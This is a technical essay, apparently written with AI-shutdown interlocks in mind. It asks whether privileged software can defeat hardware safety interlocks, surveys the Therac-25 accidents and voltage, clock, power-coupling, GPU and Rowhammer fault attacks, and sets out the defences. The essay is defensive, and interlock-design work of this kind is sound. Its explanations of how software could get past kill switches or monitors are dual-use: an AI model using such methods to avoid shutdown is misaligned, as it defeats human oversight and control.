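# Can software running on controlled hardware subvert a physical interlock?

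## What a physical interlock is and where software can reach it

A physical interlock is a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, unless a specified condition holds. Lifts, metal presses, X-ray machines and nuclear reactors all have interlocks, and engineers have mostly designed them to guard against worn parts and hurried operators. Software that works against the interlock is a different threat, and it matters for current proposals for AI "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, compares these switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants.

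The door switch of a microwave oven is a familiar interlock. Opening the door cuts power to the microwave source. eCFR's *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, the US federal rule for these ovens, defines a safety interlock as a device meant to "prevent generation of microwave energy when access to the cavity is possible". Every oven must have at least two. One of them must be out of reach of fingers and of any straight object 10 centimetres long, and if it is magnetic, a strong test magnet placed on the oven must not be able to operate it. No single broken component may disable all the interlocks. If a required interlock fails, a monitoring device must make the oven inoperable until someone repairs it.

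These switches belong in the oven's power line. In a letter to manufacturers, the FDA, the US agency that regulates the ovens, recommended putting one interlock on each side of the incoming line. An oven may also have a chip that runs the keypad and timer. That chip can close its own relay, but no current reaches the microwave source while the door switches are open. The FDA also asked manufacturers to look for wires that would bypass every interlock at once if accidentally swapped. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections.

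### Trips, fail-safe design and independence

A trip is the act by which an interlock forces the machine into its safe state. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, uses the words more narrowly in its guidance, where a trip detects that a process has passed a safe limit and shuts it down, while an interlock only prevents a dangerous action from starting. An interlock of this kind resets itself once the condition holds again, as when closing an oven's door allows it to run, but HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless someone has justified them. Others use "interlock" for shutdown systems too. *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives "safety interlock system" as another name for the sensors, logic and valves or switches that shut down an industrial process. The broader sense, which covers both trips and interlocks, is more useful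 for asking what software can defeat because the two have much the same parts.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) defines a system as fail-safe if the failure of a component, signal or utility starts an action that returns the system to a safe condition. The usual fail-safe design is de-energise to trip, in which the machine needs power to run, so a cut wire or a dead supply stops it. A typical example is a valve held open by air pressure against a spring, which closes the valve if the pressure is lost. The opposite design, energise to trip, needs power to act. Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?* describes these as the two traditional choices and notes that published guidance on choosing between them is only a paragraph or two long. De-energise to trip suits only machines that are safe when off, which generally includes computers but not a chemical reactor that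 needs continued cooling.

Fail-safe design is never complete. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* separates safe failures, which can stop a plant unnecessarily, from dangerous failures, which can keep the shutdown system from acting when needed. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia describes a typical protection system that uses relays to remove power from a motor and has a second switch-off that its self-checks activate. Even this system is "not completely fail-safe", since it retains some probability of not responding on demand. De-energise to trip also leaves a gap against hostile software, because it protects against the loss of power or a signal but not against a false signal that keeps the machine running.

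Independence is a separate property, and most of the later argument depends on it. HSE defines it as the ability of a system to act alone, without depending on or being influenced by control systems and common utilities. NRC (1997), the US nuclear regulator, lists protective-system independence, failure modes, and the separation of protection from control as distinct design criteria for reactors. A design can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. For example, a relay that opens on loss of power is fail-safe, but it is not independent if the machine's own computer supplies the current that keeps it closed, because the computer can then keep it closed indefinitely. A coupling is any path, intended or not, by which the machine can influence its interlock.

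### Five parts and three routes

A physical interlock has five parts. The NIST entry lists sensors, logic and final control elements. AIChE's *Instrumented Protective System* adds "support systems", and the power supply fits under that heading. Anything that can stop a machine also needs a way to let it start again, which is the fifth part.

| Part | Microwave oven | Industrial shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
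| Sensor | The latch or lever that the door moves | A pressure, level or temperature transmitter |
| Decision logic | The wiring: switches in series | Relays, electronic circuits or a programmable controller |
| Element that cuts the energy | The switch contacts | A valve, or a contactor (a heavy relay that feeds a motor) |
| Power supply | None; the door provides the force | Electricity or compressed air |
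| Reset or bypass | Closing the door | A reset control, or an override for maintenance |

Software has almost no way to affect the door switch. Nearly every entry in the industrial column, however, can contain a processor or depend on one, and software can reach it through a command or configuration path, a physical coupling, or false information.

A command or configuration path is a connection through which software can command a part or change its settings. Such paths usually exist for convenience. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems can affect safety functions by altering software or parameters, and asks plants to justify having them. It distinguishes connections that only monitor the plant from those that can operate it and those that can change its programs. For "smart" sensors, which contain their own software, it suggests measures such as using them in non-smart mode, with a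 plain analogue output and no remote setting. It is also cautious about motor control centres with programmable addressing, because they can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and notes that a trip signal can normally act directly on the final contactor. Overrides need authorisation and a record. The Triton malware, which attackers installed to tamper with a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017, used a command or configuration path.

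Physical coupling needs no such connection, because two circuits that share a power supply, a chip or a hot enclosure affect each other even if nobody meant them to communicate. HSE lists electromagnetic radiation and power supply disturbances among the influences that a protective system has to withstand, and notes that shared utilities can carry disturbances into the system. HSE is concerned with lightning, radios and bad mains power, but software can also cause disturbances. Plundervolt showed in 2019 that software could lower an Intel processor's voltage until the processor made calculation errors.

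When an interlock receives false information about the machine, it acts on that information as designed. The magnet test in the microwave rule guards against a simple case of this, in which a magnet makes a switch respond as if the door were shut. HSE gives a subtler example from chemical reactors, where a stirrer keeps the mixture cool. A sensor on the stirrer's shaft will still show normal speed after the blades have fallen off, so HSE recommends measuring torque instead. It also recommends comparing the protective system's reading with the control system's, but this check is of little use if both readings come through the same sensor or software.

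A designer can eliminate a command path by removing a cable, and much of the physical coupling by using separate power supplies and some distance. False information is harder to exclude, because an interlock that trips on the machine's condition has to sense that condition, and the machine can influence whatever the interlock senses.

### The adversary

The adversary considered here has full software privileges in the controlled system, meaning the machine that the interlock constrains and all the software on it. The adversary can run any program there, change any setting that software can change, and send anything over the machine's existing connections. It may also know the interlock's design in detail. It has no physical access and no accomplice in the room, so it cannot swap two wires, hold a magnet to a switch or press a reset button.

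The failure rates used in safety engineering are a poor guide to the risk from such an adversary. The lowest rate of dangerous failures that HSE allows to be claimed is one in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system and one in a billion hours for a high-integrity protective system. Those figures make sense for parts that fail at random, but software that is looking for the rare combination of conditions under which an interlock fails does not have to wait for it to occur by chance. Duplication also helps less than it seems to. HSE already regards redundant control processors of identical design as "extremely vulnerable" to common failures, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

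### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a Canadian radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The case is one of the most widely cited software accidents, and it involved no adversary. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

The machine could treat patients with electrons directly or convert the electrons into X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path for each mode. The main hazard of the design was therefore a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, so turntable position was the natural condition for an interlock to check.

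The computer on the earlier Therac-20 only added convenience to hardware that could run without it. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced the other safety conditions. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25. Three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer, which both moved the turntable and checked that it had moved correctly. The machine still had an interlock system that removed power after hardware faults, but it had no independent device to catch software errors.

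In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electrons and carried on, all within eight seconds. Setting the machine's magnets took about eight seconds, and the program could miss an edit made during that time. One routine positioned the turntable for the new entry while the beam settings still followed the old one. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The radiation had saturated the chambers that measured it, so the console showed an underdose, 6 units out of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April a second patient at the clinic received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks.

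The Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to the bug, which the students triggered by editing the treatment data in unorthodox ways. When this happened, the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The hardware protected patients but also hid the fault, since a blown fuse looked like a nuisance. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, since the flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were harmless on the Therac-20.

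The comparison is direct only for the Tyler error. The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was nonzero, and the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Leveson and Turner do not report this flaw on the Therac-20. An independent sensor on the turntable, wired to block the beam, would probably have caught the error. A consultant recommended independent verification of the turntable's position in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and the Canadian radiation regulator requested a position interlock that November. AECL installed neither at the time. It eventually added a hardware turntable interlock and a hardware circuit that stops the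 beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing.

Independent hardware on the Therac-20 stopped a dangerous command that the software had issued by mistake, and the later Therac-25, which lacked that hardware, carried the command out. This is limited evidence about hostile software, because nobody tested the Therac-20's circuits against a program written to get past them. On the Therac-25, an operator had to hit an eight-second window, or one pass in 256, by bad luck to reach the dangerous state, but an adversary in control of the program could have produced it at will.

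### From attacks on computers to attacks on interlocks

Most published attacks on hardware broke something other than an interlock. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey fault injection, which makes a chip compute wrongly by disturbing its voltage, clock or surroundings. They describe using it to bypass secure boot (the check that a computer starts only approved software), run arbitrary code, gain privileges and extract secret keys. Their real-life examples include a smart meter, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch, car control units, cryptocurrency wallets and the Firefox browser. These attacks target protections inside computers. Very few published attacks, Triton among them, targeted a device meant to shut down dangerous machinery.

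Many of the methods in the survey also require physical access to the device, so an adversary without it can't use them. Voltage and clock glitching takes equipment that costs roughly $50 to $600, and laser attacks require opening the chip's package. Liu and colleagues name Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them, as the only completely software-based method. They overlook Plundervolt and related attacks, but the software-only group is small even with those included.

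A chip behaves as guaranteed only within certain limits of voltage, timing and memory use, and attacks of this kind show that software can sometimes push it outside them. An interlock therefore has the same weakness if its logic runs on the controlled machine's processor or its trip limits are stored in that machine's memory, even if that part of the system is called a safety function.

The inference holds only for shared hardware. A flipped bit in a server's memory has no effect on a contactor in another cabinet with separate power and control signals, unless something couples the two. Liu and colleagues cite a success rate of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitching, which is enough for a thief who can keep restarting a games console. The odds are worse against an interlock that de-energises to trip and needs a person to reset it, because a failed attempt that crashes its logic may stop the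 machine. An attempt that fails without disturbing the interlock does not set the attacker back. One wrong computation at the right moment can give away a key permanently, but an attacker who wants to keep a machine running must prevent the trip for as long as the dangerous condition lasts, or change a stored setting.

The shortage of published attacks on interlocks is weak evidence that interlocks are secure, because researchers can cheaply buy phones and consoles to break but can't easily do the same with a refinery's shutdown system. An interlock described as "physical" may also depend on software. Leveson observed in 2017 that software was often replacing standard hardware interlocks in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. The attacks on computers are directly relevant to backups controlled this way.

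## Changing voltage and clock speed from software

An interlock that runs as a program works only if the processor running it computes correctly. To do so, the processor needs a suitable supply voltage and clock speed, and most systems let software change both. Since 2017, researchers have used those settings to make phones, laptops and servers miscalculate, even in protected parts of the chip that ordinary software cannot access.

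### Why software controls voltage and frequency

A processor's clock produces a steady pulse, and the chip does one small step of work on each pulse. A faster clock gets more done, but it needs a higher voltage and uses more power. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, give the standard relation for the power that a chip spends on switching:

P ∝ f · V²

Here f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. Lowering both by 10% cuts this power by about 27%, because 0.9 × 0.9² is about 0.73. Many modern processors would overheat if they ran at full speed all the time, and a phone would soon drain its battery. Manufacturers therefore use dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which raises both when the machine is busy and lowers them when it is idle.

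*CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) traces the technique to 1994 and explains why software takes part in it. Hardware regulators produce the voltage and the clock signal, but the operating system tracks how busy the machine is, so it chooses the settings and sends them to the regulators through a driver, a privileged program that operates a piece of hardware. A regulator can often produce voltages or speeds that a given processor cannot handle, partly because manufacturers use the same regulator with many processors. The Nexus 6 and Galaxy Note 4 phones, for example, used the same power chip.

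### When a signal arrives late

A chip keeps its intermediate results in registers, small circuits that store bits. On a clock pulse, one register sends its bit into a stretch of logic, and the next register captures whatever has come out when the following pulse arrives. The textbook condition for this to work is:

clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time

The register delay is the time the first register takes to put out its bit. The logic delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path through the logic, and the setup time is how long the result must hold steady before the next pulse. Tang and colleagues add a constant that depends on the chip. In *DFAulted*, Mahmoud, Dervishi and colleagues instead correct for pulses that reach the two registers at slightly different times.

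Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip runs at 1 gigahertz, with a pulse every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The register delay of 100 picoseconds, the logic delay of 700 and the setup time of 100 total 900, which leaves 100 to spare. If software raises the clock to 1.25 gigahertz, the period shrinks to 800 picoseconds and the result comes 100 picoseconds too late. Lowering the voltage causes the same failure, because the logic switches more slowly. If all three delays grow by 20%, they total 1,080 picoseconds, 80 more than the original period. The second register then captures an old value, perhaps a 0 where there should be a 1, and the program continues with the wrong bit.

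Some operations fail before others. Murdock and colleagues could not disturb additions or simple bit operations on Intel processors, but they could disturb multiplications, probably because a multiplication sends signals down a longer path. The risk also rises steeply as the margin shrinks. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), which studies graphics processors, approximates it as

P(fault) ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

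where V_min is the minimum safe voltage and β sets how steep the curve is. In a magazine article about their attack, Murdock and colleagues (2020) give an example from one Intel chip. A particular multiplication had to run about a billion times before it went wrong at one reduced voltage, but only 500,000 times at a slightly lower one. With too little undervolting nothing happens, and with too much the machine crashes. Chips of the same model can differ in where that range lies.

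### CLKSCREW and VoltJockey

CLKSCREW, the attack that Tang and colleagues published in 2017, was the first to cause such errors in a commercial device using only the device's own regulators. It targeted TrustZone on a Nexus 6 phone. TrustZone is a protection in ARM processors that keeps trusted code separate from the ordinary operating system. The attackers did not need physical access to the phone, but they did need publicly available information about it and a malicious driver in its ordinary operating system, which in practice means full control of that system.

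The separation failed because trusted and ordinary code take turns on the same processor cores and share the same regulators. Tang and colleagues extracted a secret encryption key from TrustZone. They also loaded a program they signed themselves, although the phone should accept only programs with an approved signature. An error during the signature check let the program through once in 65 attempts on average, which is close to the 1.4% rate that Liu and colleagues cite for glitching with laboratory equipment.

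The second result is more worrying for an interlock, because an attacker who gets unapproved code into the trusted part of a processor may be able to interfere with a safety function there. The attack needed only one successful error. The phone and chip manufacturers reproduced the fault within three weeks of receiving the report and began work on mitigations. Tang and colleagues doubted that any single fix would suffice, because the cause was a series of reasonable decisions about cost and battery life, made without considering security, rather than a bug.

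VoltJockey, which Qiu and colleagues published in 2019, also attacked TrustZone from privileged software, but by changing the voltage instead of the clock speed. The same group later showed that the method worked against Intel's equivalent protection, where it caused errors in a test program for encryption. Intel received their paper in late August 2019, after two other groups had reported similar attacks.

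### Plundervolt and V0LTpwn

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) lets a program place sensitive data and calculations in an "enclave" that no other software, including the operating system, can read or change. SGX also encrypts enclave memory and checks it for tampering. When researchers tried Rowhammer on it, the check detected the tampering and the whole machine halted, so SGX seemed safe from fault attacks.

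*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) lists three reasons why a CLKSCREW-style attack had seemed unlikely on Intel-type processors. Ordinary software traditionally had no direct access to the regulators. Desktops and servers do not usually run on batteries, so their power management was less aggressive. These machines also had extensive mechanisms for detecting and correcting hardware errors. The first reason no longer held by 2019, because Intel had given operating systems an undocumented way to adjust the voltage, which enthusiasts used to tune their machines without restarting them.

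Murdock and colleagues used that interface for Plundervolt. They needed root access, meaning full administrative control of the operating system, but no physical access. All nine SGX processors they tested, from six models, were vulnerable. They recovered keys from two widely used encryption methods, RSA and AES, and needed only one faulty signature for RSA. SGX's memory protection did not help, because the errors occurred inside the processor, before the results reached memory.

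Murdock and colleagues also attacked code that had nothing to do with encryption. Programs often multiply to work out where in memory an item lies, and an error in the multiplication can send data to the wrong place. The researchers produced memory errors of this kind in enclave programs that contained no bugs. This matters for safety software because its developers put much of their effort into showing that the program is correct, and a correct program can still give a wrong result on a processor that miscalculates.

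V0LTpwn had the same target and also needed root access, plus a copy of the victim program to study in advance. Kenjar and colleagues changed the results of calculations inside enclaves on several generations of Intel processors. All the cores on these processors share one voltage, so lowering it also risked errors in the attackers' own code. The processors' built-in error detection did not prevent the attack. The affected programs kept running with wrong results, so there was no crash that might have caused a trip.

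Murdock and colleagues did not regard Plundervolt as a security threat on processors without SGX. Only privileged software can change the voltage, and on such a machine privileged software already controls everything. The attack therefore gives an adversary something new only if part of the chip must be protected from the machine's own operating system, as it must be when an interlock function runs on the main processor.

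Intel (2019) rated the problem's severity as high in an advisory published on 10 December, which covered the 6th to 10th generations of Core processors and some Xeon server processors. Three independent groups had reported the problem within about three months, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find once CLKSCREW had shown where to look. A month before the advisory, Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019) had warned that a privileged user could exploit a related weakness in the voltage interface of some other Xeon processors to cause a denial of service. On its support page for the December advisory, last reviewed in May 2026, Intel says it knows of no real-world use of the vulnerabilities.

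### What Intel's fix closed

Intel's fix removes the software interface instead of making the processor tolerate low voltage. An update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, locks the voltage to its default settings. A second update, to the processor's internal code, adds the state of this lock to SGX's attestation, a report that lets someone elsewhere check how a machine is set up before trusting it. If the interface is still open, the report flags the machine as needing configuration.

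The fix depends on each computer manufacturer. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) tested three systems with the latest BIOS available. Two still allowed undervolting, and the third, built by Intel, had a new option to disable it. Dell had removed software undervolting from its machines altogether.

Attestation makes up for this unevenness when the aim is to protect secrets, because the owner can refuse to send secrets to a machine that fails the check. It does less for an interlock, because someone outside the machine would have to read the report and be able to stop the machine if the report was bad. That outside party would then be the real interlock, and the function inside the machine would only supplement it.

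Murdock and colleagues agreed with disabling the interface but called the solution "rather ad-hoc", because other routes to the power management hardware might exist. Two later attacks showed that such routes exist.

### Other ways to reach the regulator

On recent Intel systems, the voltage regulator is a separate chip on the motherboard, and the processor sends it requests over a short set of wires. Chen and colleagues found that these requests carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them. They built VoltPillager, a device costing about $30 that sends the regulator its own requests. It reproduced the Plundervolt attacks on fully updated machines and caused some new kinds of error. Someone has to open the case and connect the device, so the adversary considered here could not use it. Intel declined to address the problem, saying that SGX does not protect against attackers who open the case.

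VoltPillager showed that the voltage regulator would still act on commands from another sender after Intel had blocked one. Software could therefore still change the voltage through a different component that can send those commands, and many servers have one. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's board for remote management, is connected to the voltage regulator on some boards.

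In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) used this connection to attack a common Supermicro server board. They needed root access on the main processor, but no physical access and no password for the management controller. Weaknesses in the controller, including unauthenticated firmware upgrades, let them send commands to the regulator. The attack caused the same errors in SGX enclaves as Plundervolt had, on a machine with Intel's fix. Attestation did not reveal the problem because it doesn't cover the controller's firmware.

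Chen and Oswald also used the attack to raise the voltage far above the processor's specified maximum, which permanently destroyed a Xeon. The regulator had a circuit to protect against excessive current, but software could configure or disable it through the same connection. Of all the results here, this comes closest to defeating an interlock, because the protection was a physical circuit in a separate chip and software on the machine could still turn it off.

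Supermicro acknowledged the issue in 2022 and began looking into fixes for the affected generation of boards. The company said the attack did not work on its next generation, which checks the management controller's firmware and filters commands to the regulator. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable. The affected board also had two jumpers, small removable connectors, that could physically disconnect the regulator from the management bus. They were connected by default, and the manual did not mention them. Some other boards had no such jumpers. Software can't reinstall a jumper that a technician has removed, whereas filtering works only if the filter is correct and nobody replaces its firmware.

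Chen and Oswald attribute the weakness to the board as a whole, because components that are each secure under their own assumptions can still be unsafe in combination. A review that looked only at an interlock's processor and program would miss this kind of fault, because the vulnerable part would be a regulator, which the designers may have thought of as merely supporting hardware.

### Faults from a neighbour's power draw

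Every attack described so far sent a command to a regulator or a clock. Mahmoud and colleagues caused errors without sending such a command. They used a chip that combines an ordinary processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a block of circuits that a user can rearrange by loading a configuration file. The processor and FPGA shared a power supply. On their main test board, software could not control the processor's voltage, so there was no voltage interface to disable.

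The attackers needed permission to load a configuration onto the FPGA, or control of suitable circuits already there. They filled the FPGA with useless circuits that consume a great deal of power. The sudden demand lowered the voltage across the chip, which slowed the processor's logic until some results arrived late. Depending on the conditions, the processor carried on normally, made errors or stopped working. Mahmoud and colleagues recovered an AES key from encryption software on the processor without changing the hardware.

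The attack is the clearest published case of the physical coupling that HSE warns about in its guidance, under shared utilities. The two halves of the chip shared a power supply that couldn't hold its voltage steady under a load built to disturb it, though neither half had a design fault in the usual sense. An audit of command paths would have missed this connection because it ran through the power supply.

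If an interlock is in a separate box, it matters how far such a disturbance can travel. Mahmoud and colleagues note that components can share power at the level of the chip, the board or the data-centre rack. They cite work by Giechaskiel and colleagues, who sent hidden messages between processors, graphics chips and FPGAs on one data-centre power supply unit by varying the chips' power use. Software can therefore cause a measurable effect across a shared supply unit. However, measuring a voltage ripple is much easier than causing a wrong calculation, and the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues produced were all within a single chip.

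### Graphics processors

AI systems run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own voltage and clock settings. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes Overdrive, the first attack of this type on a GPU. Researchers used software on the main processor to send the GPU combinations of voltage and frequency outside its specification, which caused random errors in its calculations. The same researchers later made a neural network on the GPU misclassify its inputs. The survey attributes the vulnerability to a lack of safeguards in GPU power management and its tight coupling to the main processor.

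*Lightning* (2023) reports experiments on three commercial Nvidia GPUs and four widely used neural networks. Attacks meant only to reduce accuracy lowered it by 69.1% on average, and attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded 67.9% of the time. This success rate is not comparable to CLKSCREW's one in 65, because CLKSCREW needed a specific error in one signature check, while a neural network's answer depends on a huge number of small calculations.

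An adversary that controls all the software in a machine has little reason to spoil its own neural networks this way, since it could edit them directly. The GPU results matter when a network serves as a safeguard, for example by checking another program's output, and runs on a GPU whose settings that program can change. Such a monitor should count as part of the controlled system, not as an independent interlock.

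Removing the settings altogether would prevent useful undervolting. Murdock and colleagues point out that even slight undervolting greatly reduces power use and heat, which data centres value. *Faults That Fortify*, from August 2026, proposes undervolting GPUs deliberately to make image-recognition networks harder to fool. Mild undervolting adds small random errors to the calculations, while stronger undervolting makes the calculations unstable. Operators who want these benefits will keep the voltage adjustable, so an interlock's designer would be unwise to assume that the controlled machine's voltage is fixed.

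### Fixed limits, timing monitors and separate supplies

The obvious defence is a regulator that blocks unsafe settings whatever the software requests. Tang and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard. Designers have to build in the limits early, but manufacturers learn the true limits only by testing finished chips. The limits differ even between chips from the same wafer. A regulator that works with many processors also can't use one set of limits for all of them. Murdock and colleagues add that the safe voltage depends on clock speed and temperature and can change as the chip ages, so setting limits tight enough to prevent errors would require extensive testing of each chip.

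These difficulties come from running a fast processor close to its limits, and an interlock rarely needs to be fast. The logic in the example with invented numbers needed 900 picoseconds. At a clock speed of 1 megahertz instead of 1 gigahertz, it would have a million picoseconds for each step. The circuit could also run at a fixed voltage and speed, with no settings for software to change. A wide timing margin does not help if the voltage falls so low that the circuit stops working, but in a de-energise-to-trip design that failure should stop the machine.

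Another approach is to detect the late signals themselves. *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022) describes a monitor that Intel introduced in its 12th-generation Core processors. On each clock pulse, the monitor sends a signal down a chain of logic. If the voltage drops or the clock speeds up, the signal arrives late and the monitor raises an alarm. Intel permanently sets the chain's delay at the factory, choosing a value that triggers the alarm before the surrounding circuits begin to crash.

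In Intel's tests, the first version of the monitor missed some voltage glitches because the engineers had set the threshold too conservatively. After they adjusted it, the monitor detected attacks at every glitch length they tried, with no false alarms. Intel then hired Riscure, a security testing company, which tried voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks on several processors and did not get one past the monitor. This is good evidence about the attacks Riscure tried. The early failure shows that such a monitor needs testing against real disturbances, since the design alone did not reveal the wrong threshold.

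The monitor protects only a small security processor inside the chipset, not the main cores that Plundervolt attacked. Nemiroff and Tokunaga acknowledge that it will not react if voltage and clock speed rise together. This gap is less serious for timing, because a higher voltage makes the logic faster, but a monitor that only checks timing cannot protect a chip from damage by excessive voltage.

An alarm resets the security processor and leaves the rest of the chip running. This is a sensible way to protect keys, but it could be dangerous for an interlock because the machine would keep running while the interlock restarted. The alarm would have to cause a trip, and the machine would have to stay stopped until a person reset it.

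*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a more general monitor and reports measurements from 50 test chips. The monitor compares the length of each clock pulse with that of a copy made by its own delay circuits. A disturbance to the clock changes the pulse, and a disturbance to the voltage or temperature changes the copy, so either one causes a mismatch within the same clock cycle. One monitor detects nine of the twelve kinds of clock glitch that the paper distinguishes, and a pair detects all twelve. Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres and uses at most about a milliwatt.

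He and colleagues argue that an attacker could evade the monitor only by changing the clock and the logic delay to match each other, so that no signal would be late. The argument is sound for timing errors. Their chips were made with an old 65-nanometre process and ran at up to 1.26 gigahertz, well below the speed of current server processors. This is not a problem for an interlock, which could use an old, slow chip.

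An older idea is to do each calculation twice and stop if the answers differ. Murdock and colleagues suggest running both copies on the same processor, and explain that this works only if an attacker is unlikely to cause the same error in both. One of their own experiments gives some reason for doubt, because a repeated multiplication went wrong in the same bit every time. Two copies on one chip also share a voltage, so undervolting could be a common cause of failure in both. Copies on different chips with different supplies would be a better check.

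Tang and colleagues also consider giving trusted code its own regulator. They object that trusted and ordinary code run on the same core, so the machine would need to switch regulators each time it changed from one to the other, and the trusted code would need its own power management. Neither objection applies if the safety function has its own chip. Adding a separate regulator to a shared processor is expensive, but a separate circuit board ordinarily has its own.

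### Interlocks with shared and separate supplies

An interlock that runs on the controlled machine's processor should not count as a barrier against software that controls the rest of that machine. Companies with large security teams built TrustZone and SGX to protect code from the operating system, and both failed once software could disturb the voltage or clock. Intel's fix and the newer monitors make the known attacks harder, but the interlock and the software attacking it still share one power supply.

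Moving the interlock to its own core, or to its own part of the same chip, is not enough to protect it. Intel's cores shared a voltage, and the processor that Mahmoud and colleagues attacked was already separate from the FPGA beside it. A shared clock causes the same problem if the machine's software can change the clock's speed. Two chips on one board are better separated, but PMFault shows that the voltage regulator's command connections matter as much as its output. If the controlled machine can send commands to the interlock's regulator, directly or through a management controller, it can influence the interlock even though they run on separate processors.

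These attacks cannot reach an interlock that has its own chip, a fixed clock and a regulator that accepts no outside commands. A severe power disturbance could still reach the interlock if it shares a building supply with the controlled machine. A de-energise-to-trip design covers a complete loss of power, but the designer must also ensure that a partial voltage drop causes a trip, for instance with a simple circuit that cuts the output whenever the interlock's supply leaves its permitted range. That circuit needs no software, and its limits are easy to set because the interlock's voltage never has to change.

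## Flipping bits in memory

An interlock program's memory holds its trip limits, its permissions and a record of whether it has tripped. If one of these values changes, the program can act wrongly even if the processor computes correctly. Rowhammer can change these values without writing to them. The attacking program accesses only its own memory, but often enough to flip bits in adjacent rows. The attack needs no control over voltage or clock speed, and most published attacks start from an ordinary user's account.

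### How a memory cell loses its charge

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each memory cell has a capacitor, which stores one bit as electrical charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells before too much is lost. DDR5, the current type of main memory, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds.

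To read even one bit, the chip activates a whole row by connecting all its cells to a buffer. The rows are so close together that each activation lets a little charge escape from cells in the neighbouring rows. One activation does no harm, but thousands before the next refresh can drain a cell until it reads as the opposite bit. The physics is not fully settled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) shows that existing models do not match measurements of how many bits flip and in which direction, and presents simulations that fit better.

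As cells have shrunk, the number of activations needed for a first flip has fallen. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) gives thresholds of 140,000 in 2014, 4,800 in 2020, and 5,000 to 12,000 for recent DDR5 chips. The 2014 and 2020 figures count activations differently. Between refreshes, an attacker has time for up to 620,000 activations in one DDR5 bank, a section of the chip that works independently. That is over a hundred times as many as the weakest of these DDR5 chips tolerates. The industry does not expect the threshold to fall below a few thousand, which gives designers of defences a stable target.

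### How one flipped bit can hand over control

An operating system keeps programs apart with page tables, which list the blocks of physical memory that each program may use. The processor follows these tables whenever a program uses memory, and the tables are stored in DRAM.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's program has a page-table entry pointing to block 6, or 0110 in binary. If the second bit flips, the entry reads 0010 and the program has access to block 2. If block 2 holds another program's data, the attacker's program can read or change that data. If it holds a page table, the attacker's program can rewrite its own permissions and then reach all of memory. The processor is still working correctly, because it is enforcing the permissions it finds in the table.

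A trip limit could change in the same way. A limit of 80 degrees, stored in eight bits as 01010000, becomes 208 degrees if the first bit flips. Hitting that bit would be hard, because attackers cannot choose which cells are weak. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the weak cells are in different places on every memory module, so an attacker has to search each one. Page tables are an easier target than a single number because there are many of them, and an attacker who controls a page table can overwrite the limit.

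### Defences on ordinary processors

Intel saw Rowhammer failures in 2012, and Kim and colleagues published the first study in 2014. In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien, at Google, used flipped bits to give an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system's kernel. Other researchers soon did the same on phones and used flipped bits to attack web browsers.

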